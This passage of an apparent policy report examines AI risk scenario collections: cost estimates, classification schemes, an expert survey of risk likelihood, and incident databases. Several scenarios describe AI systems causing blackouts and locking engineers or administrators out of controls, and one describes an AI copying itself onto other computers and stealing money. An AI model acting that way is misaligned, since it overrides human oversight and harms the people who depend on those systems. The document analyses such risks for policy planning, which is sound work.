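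One of them is about electricity. In a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, AI systems that manage energy cause longer and longer blackouts in order to balance the grid, and by 2028 some of them block human intervention. Stix and colleagues assumed that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the EU would go unmet for three months. At the low end, that is 82 million megawatt-hours. Earlier research puts the cost of a long outage at $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour, so

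82 million × $10,000 = $0.82 trillion.

The same calculation at the high end gives $3.69 trillion, and the average is $2.26 trillion. Anyone who thinks three months is too long can change the number and do the sum again. (The *Playbook* prints the lower figure as $0.82 billion, which is an obvious slip.)

Other estimates needed bolder assumptions.

| Scenario | What the estimate is based on | Estimated cost |
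|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself onto other computers and robs financial systems | The amount stolen | $3 billion |
| AI email assistants gradually make people anxious and distrustful | Medical bills if one more US adult in 100 has an anxiety disorder | $6.32 billion a year |
| AI systems cause blackouts in the US and the EU | Undelivered electricity | $2.26 trillion |
| An AI security system locks administrators out of vital services | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole US | $13.3 trillion |
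| Humans become extinct | Average of a value for human lives and the world's total wealth | $543.5 trillion |

By these figures, annoying email software does more damage than an AI that has escaped onto other computers and is bribing people with stolen money. The theft estimate counts only the stolen money, not whatever the AI does next. The hurricane estimate is an average of $1.28 trillion and $25.4 trillion, so it could be about ten times too high. The extinction estimate values each life at $50,000, half the amount per death that the MIT severity scale implies.

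Stix and colleagues then defined three degrees of loss of control.

| Degree | Meaning | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain, below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent and total, such as human extinction | 4 |

The $1.4 billion comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks. The assessment set a threshold of $1 billion for cyberattacks on data, which Stix and colleagues adjusted for inflation, and a much lower one, $100 million, for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. The *Playbook* would therefore class an AI malfunction that did $500 million of damage to a power grid as a deviation, although a cyberattack that did the same damage would be a national-level event in the US assessment.

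The three degrees are supposed to reflect both severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing). But Stix and colleagues couldn't find separate figures for persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both. Every scenario therefore falls on a diagonal line on their chart, which has one axis for each. A brief failure looks the same as a long one with the same total cost. The axes are also logarithmic, so the blackouts score about 84 out of 100 and extinction scores 100, although extinction costs 240 times as much.

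None of the 12 scenarios falls below the threshold, and Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" shouldn't cover smaller events. That definition is reasonable, but the 12 scenarios are weak evidence about the literature. People seldom write long scenarios about small failures, and the 28 scenarios without a cost estimate could fall anywhere on the scale. Half of the 12 also come from two publications.

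Requiring a price affects the selection in other ways. Extinction may be over-represented because, as Stix and colleagues point out, it is easy to price. They left out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, which excludes the gradual loss of control that Chin describes. A policymaker who read only the *Playbook*'s 12 scenarios could conclude that loss of control is nearly always sudden.

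### One blackout under three schemes

After gathering scenarios, a compiler must sort them. One of three common schemes uses MIT's two taxonomies. Another, from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, sorts risks by four causes: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The third, from the International AI Safety Report, divides risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risk.

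The table shows where the invented grid attack would probably go, next to a second blackout that also kills 200 people. The second blackout involves no attackers. The operator has put an AI system in charge of the grid, and the system cuts off a region to balance supply and demand, then blocks the engineers who try to overrule it.

| Scheme | Extremists attack the grid | An AI system cuts the power |
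|---|---|---|
| MIT, by cause | Human, intentional, after deployment | AI, intentional, after deployment |
| MIT, by domain | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Rogue AI |
| International AI Safety Report | Misuse | Malfunction |

The three schemes agree on the attack and direct attention to the extremists. The MIT classification also correctly places the risk after deployment, but a reader who filters for decisions before deployment won't see the attack, even though one of the most important decisions in the scenario is the developer's choice to release a model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards.

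Sorting by the four causes better prompts readers to ask why the developer did that. If the company released the model early because a rival was about to release one, competition is part of the cause, and a rule that binds both companies might do more good than another police unit. But this helps only if the compiler lets an entry have two causes. In MIT's domain taxonomy, a risk can in principle span several domains, but the coders put each entry only in the most relevant one. The grid attack wouldn't appear under "competitive dynamics" or "governance failure", even if both had contributed.

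The International AI Safety Report's three classes are the easiest to remember, and they roughly match how governments divide up work. Security agencies deal with misuse, product regulators with malfunctions, and economic and social ministries with much of the rest. But each class is very broad. "Malfunction", for example, covers both an AI system that gives bad medical advice and one that nobody can switch off.

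Two databases could both use the label "intentional" and disagree about whether it applies to the second blackout. In MIT's definition, an outcome is intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal. The AI system expected the region to lose power, so the blackout qualifies, although nobody wanted anyone to die. It probably wouldn't qualify under Chin's scheme, where intent depends on whether somebody means to cause harm.

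The meaning of "systemic" varies just as much. The International AI Safety Report uses it for harms that come from widespread use of AI, such as damage to the labour market, and puts misuse and malfunction in separate classes. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) follows the EU's AI Act in defining systemic risks as large-scale threats to whole societies or economies, and includes loss of control among them. A large enough attack on a power grid could be a systemic risk under the Act's definition but misuse in the International AI Safety Report.

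Translating from one scheme to another can also lose information. The MIT coders assigned the risks from Hendrycks and colleagues' overview to 6 of the 24 subdomains, none of which is specifically about accidents inside organisations. The closest is probably "governance failure", which mainly covers regulation and oversight that don't keep pace with AI. A reader who knows the overview only through the Repository could easily miss that it treats organisational accidents as one of four main causes of catastrophic risk.

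None of the three schemes groups the two blackouts together, because all of them sort mainly by how the trouble starts. How the blackout started hardly matters to a hospital whose generators are running out of fuel. In both cases, engineers who could restart the grid by hand would save lives, provided the AI system couldn't lock them out of the manual controls. A compiler could show what the two scenarios have in common by adding a label for the system that fails, such as electricity or banking, and another for the measures that would help.

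### What the number of entries means

The Repository's total of 1,725 includes both categories and their subcategories, so it is not a count of separate dangers. For example, a framework's "Privacy risks" category and an item within it about models that leak sensitive information can each have an entry in the database.

The same risk can also appear in several documents. The 74 frameworks include three related lists that Weidinger and colleagues published in 2021, 2022 and 2023. The first two each cover 13 subdomains. Another framework, by McleaN and colleagues, reviews 16 earlier articles, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024). A risk from one of those articles could therefore enter the database through the review and again through any other framework that repeats it.

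The *Playbook* has a small version of the same problem. Two of its 12 scenarios are endings from Critch and Russell that seem to be branches of one story. In the best case, people shut down a network of automated companies and suffer decades of economic hardship, and in the worst case, humanity dies out before they can do so.

Collections also differ in how finely they divide the subject. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* started with 1,781 documents, used 86 of them, and arrived at 13 categories of risk and 50 sources that contribute to them. Its list is far shorter than MIT's mainly because its compilers merged similar items, while MIT's kept the original entries. Merging makes a list easier to read, but it can join things that only sound alike. "Privacy" can mean that a model reveals somebody's medical records or that a government is watching its citizens, and the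 two problems need different laws.

The number of entries in a class is an equally poor guide to its importance. Toxic content accounts for 8% of MIT's entries, and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm account for 5%, but 60% of the documents mention the weapons class and only 33% mention toxic content. Toxic content has more entries because the documents that cover it divide it into more pieces. Similarly, risks from interacting AI systems make up 3% of the entries but appear in 7% of the documents, while competition between developers makes up 1% of the entries but appears in 21%.

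The share of documents is the better of the two figures, because one long list can't inflate it much. But it only measures how many writers thought of a risk. Slattery and colleagues say the Repository doesn't capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact.

### ORCG's review of 36 taxonomies

ORCG, the group behind the planned AI Risk Explorer, did a similar, smaller review before the MIT team began its search. *Revisión sistemática de taxonomías de riesgos asociados a la Inteligencia Artificial* (Bas Graells, Tinoco Devia et al., 2024) reviews 36 taxonomies of AI risk from 2010 onwards. It follows PRISMA, a standard set of rules for reporting systematic reviews, and produces a taxonomy of threats and of "risk vectors". MIT's rules would have excluded the article because it is in Spanish.

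ORCG called for more work on the pathways to catastrophe and concluded that researchers also need to consider emerging risks and bridge the gap between present and future harms. The MIT figures are consistent with the point about emerging risks, since few frameworks mention interacting AI systems. However, the two teams probably read many of the same documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had studied different literatures.

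In separate work on applying the EU's AI Act in Spain, published under the name Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, the group gave policymakers just two classes of risk, adversarial and structural. Adversarial risks come from the direct action of an agent, such as a rogue group or a state. The grid attack is clearly adversarial. Two classes are quick to learn, but they would be little help to someone looking for one scenario among hundreds.

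### Linking risks to incidents and laws

Shared classes are most useful when they connect different kinds of information. The AI Risk Navigator, the explorer that the MIT AI Risk Initiative released in April 2026, has a page for each of the 24 subdomains. It covers risks, incidents, governance documents and measures that could reduce risk.

The developers describe their approach as "co-location rather than synthesis", so an official preparing a law on AI and cyberattacks still has to work out how the items on a page relate. An incident and a law may appear together because both concern cyberattacks, even if the law would have done nothing to prevent the incident. The developers also warn that the governance documents come disproportionately from the United States, so an empty space on a page doesn't prove that no country has acted. They plan to link each type of risk systematically to the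 measures that would reduce it, but haven't done so yet.

Each incident is also listed under only one domain, even when it involves several. If both invented blackouts happened, the attack would probably appear on the page for cyberattacks and weapons, and the AI system's mistake on the page for AI that pursues its own goals. An official who opened only one page would miss the other blackout, although a keyword search for "power grid" might find both.

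This makes the accuracy of the classification more important than it was when the Repository was a single list. Slattery and colleagues haven't formally tested whether people outside the team would classify a new risk the same way they would. Another coder could reasonably decide that the AI system in the second blackout was just unreliable, and choose "lack of capability or robustness" instead. That would move one row in a spreadsheet, but in the Navigator it would also change which past incidents and laws the official sees next to the blackout.

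## Rating how likely and how severe each scenario is

A minister can't tell from a list of 1,725 risks which ones to deal with first. To find out, Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy. The experts judged how much harm each type of risk might do by 2030 and how likely that harm was. They didn't rate individual scenarios, so the invented attack on the power grid has no score of its own. It falls under the broad class "weapons and cyberattacks".

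### How the experts gave their ratings

The research team recruited people by emailing conference attendees, authors and professional contacts from its own database, asking them to nominate colleagues, publishing a self-nomination form, and approaching others through professional networks. The emails and nominations led to 826 invitations, and 163 of those invited (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 panel members (40% of the panel) seem to have come through the form and the networks, where the team couldn't track response rates.

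Each expert needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of work on AI governance and risk. Of those who gave an employer, 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at leading AI companies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say the bank didn't influence the data or the analysis.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm, with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks.

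For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among the five levels of severity. Someone might put 5 points on negligible harm, 10 on minor, 35 on substantial, 30 on severe and 20 on catastrophic. That expert thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and the average severity is

(5 × 1 + 10 × 2 + 35 × 3 + 30 × 4 + 20 × 5) ÷ 100 = 3.5.

Each expert rated the likelihood and severity of the scenarios twice, under different assumptions. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept this second description short, because a figure such as a percentage of national income might have influenced the answers. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined quite different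 policies.

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's answers, along with anonymous reasons for them, and could change their own ratings. In total, 214 experts (79%) completed all three rounds.

### What they expected

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval for the average chance | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
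|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five were still above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

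The ranking of the risks depends on which column a reader uses. Average severity treats the step from minor to substantial harm as equal to the step from severe to catastrophic, although "substantial" covers at most 99 deaths and "catastrophic" starts at a million. False information ranks fifth by average severity, but AI systems that pursue their own goals (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%) have a higher chance of catastrophe. A policymaker who cares mainly about the worst outcomes should rank the risks by the chance of catastrophe.

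Mitigation made the biggest difference to some of the risks with the highest ratings. For example, experts' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from competition between developers fell from about 17% to 7%. Experts may think competition is relatively easy to manage, or that efforts to manage it are already under way. A risk that starts at 17% also has more room to fall than one that starts at 10%. Saeri and colleagues say their data can't separate these explanations.

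The intervals in the table show how precisely the survey measures the panel's average. Individual experts disagreed far more than the intervals might suggest. For weapons and cyberattacks, the interval is 12.4 points wide with 84 raters, which implies a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of an answer from the average) of about 29 points. Nobody can give a chance below zero, so an average of 21% with that much spread means many experts gave low figures and a minority gave very high ones. If 35% of the experts had answered 60% and everyone else had answered zero, the survey would have produced about the same average and interval.

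The statement "experts put the chance at 21%" may describe the view of very few experts. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the panel disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and they did not test the severity ratings for consensus.

The experts also rated how exposed different groups are to each risk and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. They considered AI users and the general public the most exposed. They gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The firms that supply computing power and data scored low on both, although some experts argued that these firms decide which models and safety checks their customers can get.

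Information, finance and national security were rated the most vulnerable of 14 sectors. The list is too coarse for an energy minister, because it puts utilities in the same sector as transport, warehouses and shops and gives them all one rating.

### Combining the percentages

Eighteen risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe might sound like near-certain disaster. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were all independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

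1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85,

or 85%. If the risks overlapped completely, so that all eighteen were the same catastrophe under different names, the chance would be 10%. The experts didn't estimate the combined figure, and Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a high one, because the catastrophes are probably correlated.

If the ratings are right, some of the scenarios must overlap. Eighteen scenarios with a 10% chance each add up to 180%, so in some possible futures several of these catastrophes happen, or one catastrophe counts under several scenarios.

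One disaster can be counted under several risks. Suppose the grid attack spreads to several countries and does $100 billion of damage, enough to be catastrophic on the MIT scale. It is a cyberattack that depends on an AI model with dangerous capabilities, and competition between developers and weak governance may both have contributed. Four experts who each rated one of these risks could all have had this blackout in mind.

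The study's documents are inconsistent about whether the taxonomy's classes overlap. According to a supplement, the team chose the taxonomy partly because its classes were designed not to overlap. But according to a footnote in the main paper, the classes for weapons and dangerous capabilities do overlap in practice, and an AI system that helps to make a biological weapon could belong in both.

Shared causes lower the combined figure, as they did for the twenty routes to catastrophe earlier. Suppose that each of the eighteen risks still has an overall chance of 10%, but all of them depend on one condition, such as developers releasing very capable models without adequate safeguards, and are otherwise independent.

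| How the eighteen risks are related | Chance of each catastrophe if the shared condition holds | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| They are all the same event | No separate condition | 10% |
| The shared condition has a 20% chance | 50% | 20% |
| The shared condition has a 50% chance | 20% | 49% |
| They are independent | No shared condition | 85% |

In the two middle rows, the chance of at least one catastrophe is almost exactly the chance of the shared condition, because a catastrophe is nearly certain once that condition holds. The most useful question to ask the panel might therefore have been how likely that condition was.

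The risks are probably closer to overlapping completely than to being independent. Competition and weak governance can cause catastrophes mainly by making other risks worse, and several of the remaining risks depend on the same very capable models. Environmental harm and unemployment are more separate, since they can result from ordinary, successful use of AI. If the eighteen risks formed four independent groups, with complete overlap inside each group, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 34%, compared with 85% if all eighteen were independent. The number of groups is a guess.

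With the panel's actual averages, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at least 21.5%, because it can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one. Even for the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations, the combined chance could be anywhere from 12%, if they overlap completely, to 46%, if they are independent.

### Who the experts are

The panel may have been unusually worried about AI. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risks are likely to be more concerned than those who don't, and each person rated only the risks closest to their own work. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America. They also cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy did. They chose specialists anyway because a general forecaster may not know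 enough to distinguish 24 technical risks.

Forecasters in an earlier tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The MIT panel's figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of that range. However, the tournament set its threshold for a catastrophe at about 800 million deaths, compared with one million in the MIT study, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the different thresholds rather than the different forecasters.

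Saeri and colleagues also say that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is weak support, because a forecast of 2% is within an order of magnitude of 20%. The Metaculus forecast they cite also has a different threshold, of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses.

The ranking is also less reliable when people rate only the risks they are familiar with. If environmental harm scores 12% and another risk scores 9%, the difference may come from which 34 people rated environmental harm. The catastrophic level for environmental damage starts at the devastation of a continent. It is hard to imagine data centres' use of energy and materials causing that by 2030, so some of the 34 may have been thinking of $100 billion in costs instead.

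One question avoids this problem because every expert could choose from all 24 risks when naming the three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and concentration of power came second, with 23.5%. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the leading risk got only about twice that share. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this question but twentieth by severity. The top two risks also ranked high by severity, which makes them safer choices as priorities than risks that ranked high on only one measure.

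The ratings are also from late 2025. According to the Harvard Gazette, AI agents from four leading companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. The same experts might well rate cyberattacks differently today.

### What they counted as a catastrophe

TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* calls the study's threshold for catastrophe "deliberately high", while Saeri and colleagues call it more lenient than the earlier tournament's. Both descriptions are fair, because a million deaths is an extraordinary event but $100 billion in losses can build up from ordinary events.

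A reader who sees a percentage for discrimination can't tell whether the raters added up losses over several years or counted each year separately, and the choice can change the rating. One expert thought that practical measures would struggle to keep the cost of biased AI below $20 billion a year. Over five years, that adds up to $100 billion, which the scale counts as a catastrophe. If each year counts separately, $20 billion falls into the scale's gap between "severe" and "catastrophic".

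The team had already raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after testing the survey on six experts, partly because some risks were causing more than $10 billion in damage every year. Under the lower threshold, those risks would have counted as catastrophes before the five-year period began.

Another expert asked whether the survey meant the total harm from AI or only the extra harm compared with a world without it. The expert's example was a statistical formula that overestimates how well some patients' kidneys work, so fewer of them get transplants and more die. A better blood test exists, but it is more expensive and their insurance might not cover it. If they wouldn't get that test anyway, it's unclear how many of the deaths to blame on the formula.

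Saeri and colleagues reply that a survey of 24 very different risks needs some common scale, and that theirs was the best they could find. They suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on a better one. They also say that small changes to the scale could move individual risks above or below 10%, so the headline count of 18 is less certain than it seems. Even false information, one of the five most severe risks, has an interval that extends below 10%.

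### Small probabilities

Dividing 100 points among five levels is a poor way to record very small chances. An expert who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand, and answers in whole points, has to choose between 0 and 1, and 1 overstates the chance tenfold. An expert who has no idea and spreads the points evenly gives catastrophe 20%, which is close to the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities.

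The experts didn't all spread their points evenly across the severity levels, since that would give every risk an average severity of 3.0, and the top five are all above 3.4. But cautious answers could explain why no risk's average chance of catastrophe fell below 5%, even with mitigations. The average would be 5% if every rater put 5 points on catastrophe just in case, or if a tenth of them put 50 points there and the rest put none. One expert wrote that a catastrophe from toxic content alone was unlikely within five years, but still gave it a small chance.

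The experts couldn't properly rate one of the 24 risks, the welfare of AI systems. The severity scale has no column for harm to AI, so the experts were told to adapt the human rights column. Several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their charts for this reason, but still included it when they said all 24 risks were above 5%.

### No past cases to check against

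Nobody can check forecasts of AI catastrophes against outcomes, because no such catastrophe has happened. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can check whether it rains on 20% of the days when they forecast a 20% chance. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about risks without historical examples, such as concentration of power, than about risks such as cybercrime, where they can start from past losses.

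Waiting until 2030 won't show whether the panel's figures are accurate. If the eighteen risks are independent, the figures imply only a 15% chance of no catastrophe by then, so five years without one would make the experts look too pessimistic. If the risks overlap completely, the figures imply a 90% chance of the same result, and we would learn almost nothing from it.

The lower levels of the scale would be a better test. The experts also gave probabilities for substantial harm, which starts at a single death or $1 million in losses, and there should be many such cases by 2030. If those probabilities turn out to be far too high, the panel's figures for catastrophe will deserve less trust, though accuracy about small harms wouldn't prove that the panel was right about large ones.

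The Breakthrough Journal article that criticised single probabilities of doom also objects to the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking claims about catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues partly agree, describing their percentages as a summary of what experts believe and the 10% line as a convenient reference point.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative says on its page about the study that most established risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. The paper supports a similar claim with guidelines from two US agencies that run dams. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, which would be alarming for a dam. But a limit for dams doesn't transfer easily to an average of beliefs that range from near zero to more than 50%, because engineers can inspect a dam and look up how often similar ones have failed.

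### Acting without probabilities

Governments can also plan without these numbers, as Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) argue in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a December post on the OECD's AI policy website. The post presents *A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, which three researchers wrote with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

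People face a risk when they can estimate how likely an event is and how bad it would be, and uncertainty when they can't estimate one or both of these reliably. For example, a government may know that AI can help with certain hacking tasks but be unable to estimate reliably how many more successful attacks there will be. Such estimates are difficult because there is little past data, the models keep changing, and their behaviour in tests doesn't always match their behaviour in use.

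Waiting for better evidence could be dangerous because the harm may happen first. AI use is also spreading. The share of firms in OECD countries that use AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025.

The guide therefore recommends three aims that don't depend on a forecast: reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far harm spreads, and stay able to adapt as knowledge improves. A government could apply these aims to the power grid, for example.

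| Aim | What it might mean for the grid |
|---|---|
| Reduce vulnerabilities | Separate the operator's office computers from its control systems |
| Limit the spread of harm | Design the grid so that one region can fail without taking down its neighbours, and store more fuel at hospitals |
| Keep the capacity to adapt | Train engineers to restart the grid by hand, and review the security rules every year |

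None of these measures requires anyone to decide whether the chance of an attack is 2% or 20%. Most would also help if a storm or an AI system's mistake cut the power. The approach is therefore most useful in the three situations where the expert ratings are weakest: when specialists disagree widely, when risks overlap, and when nobody has seen the event before.

Other groups have reached similar conclusions. RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) argues that the central goal of AI policy should be resilience, the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, from the Washington think tank AEI, argues that conventional risk management suits older, rule-based software but not generative AI, which keeps adapting and interacts unpredictably with human societies.

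*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, supports resilience but says governments have been reluctant to invest in it. The essay blames slow policymaking in the US federal government and the fact that rules for a few AI companies are easier to justify than changes across society. For example, separating the networks of every power company is a lot of work for a threat that may never arrive.

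### Dividing a budget

The Mila approach is hard to apply when a government can't afford to protect everything. Almost any public service has vulnerabilities, and a government that can't say which failures are more likely has no obvious reason to protect the power grid before the banks or the water supply.

Suppose separating the grid operator's networks costs $30 million a year and halves an attack's chance of success. In the earlier step-by-step calculation, which used invented figures, the expected damage from attacks was $90 million a year. The measure would therefore save $45 million a year, more than it costs. If attacks were a third as likely, it would save only $15 million, and the government would do better to spend the money elsewhere. To decide, the government needs an estimate of how likely attacks are, as well as the knowledge that the grid is vulnerable.

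Decisions still depend on probabilities when a scenario collection leaves them out. A finance ministry that pays to strengthen the power grid but refuses to pay for a vaccine stockpile has probably assumed something about how likely a blackout and a pandemic are. Others can challenge that assumption only if the ministry writes it down.

The MIT ratings don't supply the missing number. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks covers everything from a state's autonomous weapons to one person with an ordinary AI tool, and it is for harm at least 20 times as costly as the $5 billion blackout. The study also didn't cover which measures work or what they cost, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The database in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* lists more than 2,200 ways to reduce AI risks, sorted by categories such as who should act, when, and against which risk, but none of its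 five taxonomies covers cost or effectiveness.

A government can still get some way with a rough estimate. In the example, the network measure prevents half of the expected loss from a $5 billion blackout, so it pays for itself if the chance of a successful attack is above

$30 million ÷ (0.5 × $5 billion) = 1.2% a year.

Experts who can't agree whether the chance is 3% or 30% can still agree that the measure is worth paying for, because both figures are above the 1.2% threshold. If their estimates range from 0.1% to 3%, the decision depends on who is right, and the government knows it needs to investigate that probability. A measure that halves the damage from any long blackout, such as training engineers to restart the grid by hand, is easier to justify at the same price, because the chances of blackouts from attacks, AI errors and storms all count towards the 1.2%.

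## Keeping a collection up to date

The cost-benefit calculation for the power grid depends on how well AI models can hack, how the operator runs its networks and what a blackout costs. All of these change, so an entry that was accurate when written can mislead a minister a year later.

The maintainer first looks for new material, such as test results, incident reports and research papers, and then checks each item against the entry's fields, because most of it won't matter to any given entry. One step in the grid scenario depends on finding an unknown flaw in grid software, so a test in which a freely downloadable model finds one would change the entry, but another report of a deepfake scam would not. If the maintainer then raises the chance of finding a flaw from 0.2 to 0.4, the chance of the whole attack doubles to 0.006 and the expected damage rises from $90 million to $180 million a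 year. A measure that halves the risk would now save $90 million a year instead of $45 million.

After revising the entry, the maintainer records what changed, when and why, and keeps the old text where readers can find it. A ministry may have quoted the 0.003 in a budget request, and its staff need to be able to tell whether they copied it wrongly or the figure has since changed. Finally, the maintainer retires entries that are out of date, for instance because every operator has closed the route they describe. Retired entries belong in an archive so that people can still check old forecasts against events.

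Publishers use four main methods to find and add new material.

### Numbered versions

The MIT AI Risk Repository grows in numbered versions, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative announces on its website.

| Version | Date | Frameworks added | Risks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | About 770 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | About 300 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | About 600 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | About 200 |

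A numbered version is easy to cite, and two officials who both use Version 4 know they have the same list. But the method is slow. Five of the nine documents in the December 2025 update dated from 2023 or 2024, and the UK government's paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit was added two years after the summit. A new kind of event can enter the Repository only after somebody has included it in a framework and the team has processed that framework.

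The version notes also list only additions. The rounded figures in the table add up to about 1,870 risks, 145 more than the Repository's published total of 1,725. Rounding might explain the gap, or the team might have removed or merged some entries; a list of removals would show which. The announcement of Version 4 gives a total of over 1,700 risks near the top but over 1,600, from 65 frameworks, near the bottom. Version 3 had 65 frameworks, so the team apparently didn't update the later paragraph.

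### Incident reports

Members of the public and experts submit reports, such as news articles and company statements, to the AI Incident Database, and editors group the reports of one event under a single incident number. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By mid-November 2026, incident numbers had reached 1828.

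Part of this growth reflects what the editors had time to look for. They added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of those concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election led him to search the local press for older cases that foreign media had ignored. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The search was worthwhile, but a chart of incidents by country would make Kosovo look like a centre of AI harm.

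The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the incidents in this database. Simon Mylius, who built the tool, describes in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) how it sends the model two requests for each incident. In response to the first, the model summarises the reports, lists the harms and picks a class from each of MIT's taxonomies. In response to the second, it rates the severity of each type of harm. For these ratings the model is given only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. The tool stores a short reason for every decision, so a person can look up why an incident was classified as it was.

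Spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Two points is the distance from "minor" to "severe" on the scale in the MIT expert survey. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful check, in which two expert reviewers and eight models classified the same ten incidents. The reviewers often disagreed about severity, with an agreement score of 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. After the team improved the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the reviewers' level of agreement on all five classifications.

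That result is weaker than it seems because the team improved the instructions using the same ten incidents on which it then scored the model. The team also compared the model with the answers the reviewers agreed on after discussion, but compared the reviewers with each other using their answers from before discussion, which probably contained more careless mistakes. The team plans to run a larger study, with some incidents held back for testing, and then reclassify the whole database.

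Reclassifying old incidents can create the appearance of a trend. An older edition of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, classified 35% of incidents as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, while the current edition puts the share at 26%. The older edition seems to have covered about 1,200 incidents and the current one covers about 1,600, so both have roughly 420 high-risk incidents. The percentages alone don't show whether hardly any of the 400 newer incidents were high-risk, which is possible if most were deepfake scams, or whether the tool now classifies some of the old ones differently.

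In the older edition, malicious actors also accounted for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those from 2025. Of the 426 incidents in this class, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Criminals probably used AI more in 2025, as tools for faking voices and video improved. But scams are also more likely to be reported, because victims complain and newspapers cover them, whereas a company may never find out that its AI system is rejecting good job applicants. The 57% is a share of reported incidents, so a government that divided its budget in the same proportions would neglect harms that go unnoticed.

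### News monitoring

The OECD has automated the search for incidents as well as the sorting. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or neither. They also classify the individual articles, and if those labels differ, the event gets the most common one. Another model writes a title and summary from three leading articles and checks whether the event is already in the monitor.

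The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* runs every day with little human effort. By mid-November 2026 it held about 18,935 incidents and hazards, ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Much of the difference comes from what each collection counts as an incident or hazard. The hazards added to the Monitor on 10 November included a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs in Germany over 15 years and a report that Microsoft was lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts.

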